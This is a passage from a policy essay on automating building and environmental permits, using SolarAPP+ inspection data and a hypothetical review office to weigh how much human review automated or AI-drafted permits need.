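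NLR's *SolarAPP+ Performance Review (2024 Data)* (2026), from the same laboratory under its new name, reports that contractors submitted 37,393 permits through the software in 2024. The typical project passed inspection 12 business days sooner than one with a traditional permit, and local governments saved around 18,400 hours of staff time.

*SolarAPP+ Performance Review (2023 Data)* (Cook, Akar and colleagues, 2024) compared inspection results for projects without batteries in 11 cities and counties. In seven of them, projects with automatic permits failed inspection no more often than other projects. But they failed more often overall because of Phoenix, which issued the most automatic permits.

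| Data | Automatic permits | Traditional permits |
|---|---|---|
| 2021, share of inspections failed | 17% | 27% |
| 2023, share of projects that failed at least once | 35% | 29% |
| 2023, same measure without Phoenix | 23% | 26% |

NREL did not consider the failure rates in the 2021 data significantly different. The 2023 comparison did not adjust for differences between contractors who use the software and those who don't. The software looks better when Phoenix is left out, but Phoenix used it most, so its results are especially relevant to an agency thinking of automating most of its permits.

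These failure rates are also a weak test of whether the software approves bad designs. Cook and colleagues found that 78 percent of the failures with a known cause involved poor installation work, which no plan review could have caught. About 17 percent involved a missing checklist or an installation that did not match the approved plan. The rates are better evidence that inspection matters, because between a quarter and a third of the traditionally permitted projects failed at least once even though a person had reviewed their plans.

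Whether to remove a gate depends on how much harm remains after the later inspection. Cook and colleagues put the time for a manual solar review at 25 to 60 minutes, which would cost $25 to $60 at $60 an hour. Suppose 4 percent of automatic permits are wrong, inspectors catch nine in ten of those errors, and each one they catch costs $200 to fix. If each error they miss does $5,000 of harm, the expected loss per permit is

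0.04 × (0.9 × $200 + 0.1 × $5,000) = about $27

Even a perfect review would save at most $27 per permit, so it would hardly be worth its cost. But if missed errors did an average of $50,000 of harm, perhaps because some caused house fires, the expected loss would be about $207 per permit and the review would be worth keeping. The argument for automatic permits therefore depends on inspectors catching nearly all the dangerous mistakes.

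The inspection is the only stage at which a person checks a project permitted through SolarAPP+, so any change to it is important. The California Energy Commission (2025) has considered a grant to add virtual inspections, which could save inspectors a lot of driving. But inspectors would see what the contractor chose to film instead of looking wherever they liked. If software later judged the video as well, no person would check the project at any stage.

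Australia uses inspections as another way to monitor quality. According to the Clean Energy Regulator's *Inspections update no. 24*, the agency inspected 2,586 rooftop solar systems in its 2024–25 program and rated 18.7 percent substandard, down from 22.6 percent the year before. These rates aren't comparable with American ones because the standards differ, but an agency that repeats such inspections every year can detect a decline in quality.

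Automatic permits suit cases where the rules are clear, the harm is reversible, and an inspection actually happens. Filling a wetland meets none of these conditions well. Staff have to judge whether a less damaging site exists, and an inspection after the fill comes too late to prevent the loss of the marsh.

Sheridan makes a similar distinction. He considers AI reliable for structured tasks whose mistakes people can correct before a decision becomes final, but not for final determinations that weigh competing public interests. SolarAPP+ suggests he could go a little further, since a final permit can also be automatic if its mistakes are easy to fix. He is right that agencies should decide what to automate before vendors do. He reports that at a 2025 workshop, a software company's chief executive demonstrated a tool that cut the drafting of an environmental report from weeks to under 20 minutes,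 and said his goal was full automation. An audience member worried that permits would "just become checkboxes."

An agency can also remove sign-off requirements gradually. It could review every permit of a given type until its checks show a low enough error rate, then issue that type automatically. It would still have to keep rechecking a random sample, because the software or the building code may change later.

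### Six reviewers and 9,000 cases

When the imaginary office gave every case an hour, reviewers missed 180 of its 360 wrong drafts. Suppose 6,000 of the 9,000 applications are for simple projects like rooftop solar, which inspectors already visit under a separate budget. The office could issue those permits automatically and divide its reviewers' 9,000 hours like this:

| Work | Hours a year |
|---|---|
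| Planting 100 errors, at 1 hour to prepare each and 2.5 hours to review it | 350 |
| Second reviews of 300 signed permits, at 2.5 hours each | 750 |
| Reviewing the 3,000 harder cases | 7,900 |

Reviewers would have just over two and a half hours for each harder case, including time to answer questions before the draft opens and to write a reason at the end. If 4 percent of those drafts are wrong and reviewers catch 80 percent of the errors, they miss 24. If 4 percent of the automatic permits are also wrong and inspectors catch 80 percent, they miss another 48. The total number of missed errors falls from 180 to 72, and most of those are in projects where mistakes do less damage. But 192 applicants would have to fix work they had already done, a cost that doesn't appear in the office's budget.

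The estimate of 80 percent may be too optimistic, because understanding an AI draft as well as one's own might take five hours. If reviewers catch only half of the errors in the harder cases, they miss 60 instead of 24. The planted errors would probably reveal this within the first six months. The second reviews might not, because 300 files would contain about six errors instead of two or three, and a difference that small could be due to chance. The second reviews are still worth doing because they can find kinds of mistakes that nobody thought to plant.

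Most of the improvement depends on the assumption that two-thirds of the applications are simple. If only 2,000 were simple, each of the other 7,000 would get about 1.2 hours, hardly more than before. If all 9,000 were wetland fills, the office would need 12 reviewers to spend even two hours on each. With six reviewers, the director would learn from the planted errors that her staff were missing half of the wrong drafts, and the only good remedy would be to hire more people.
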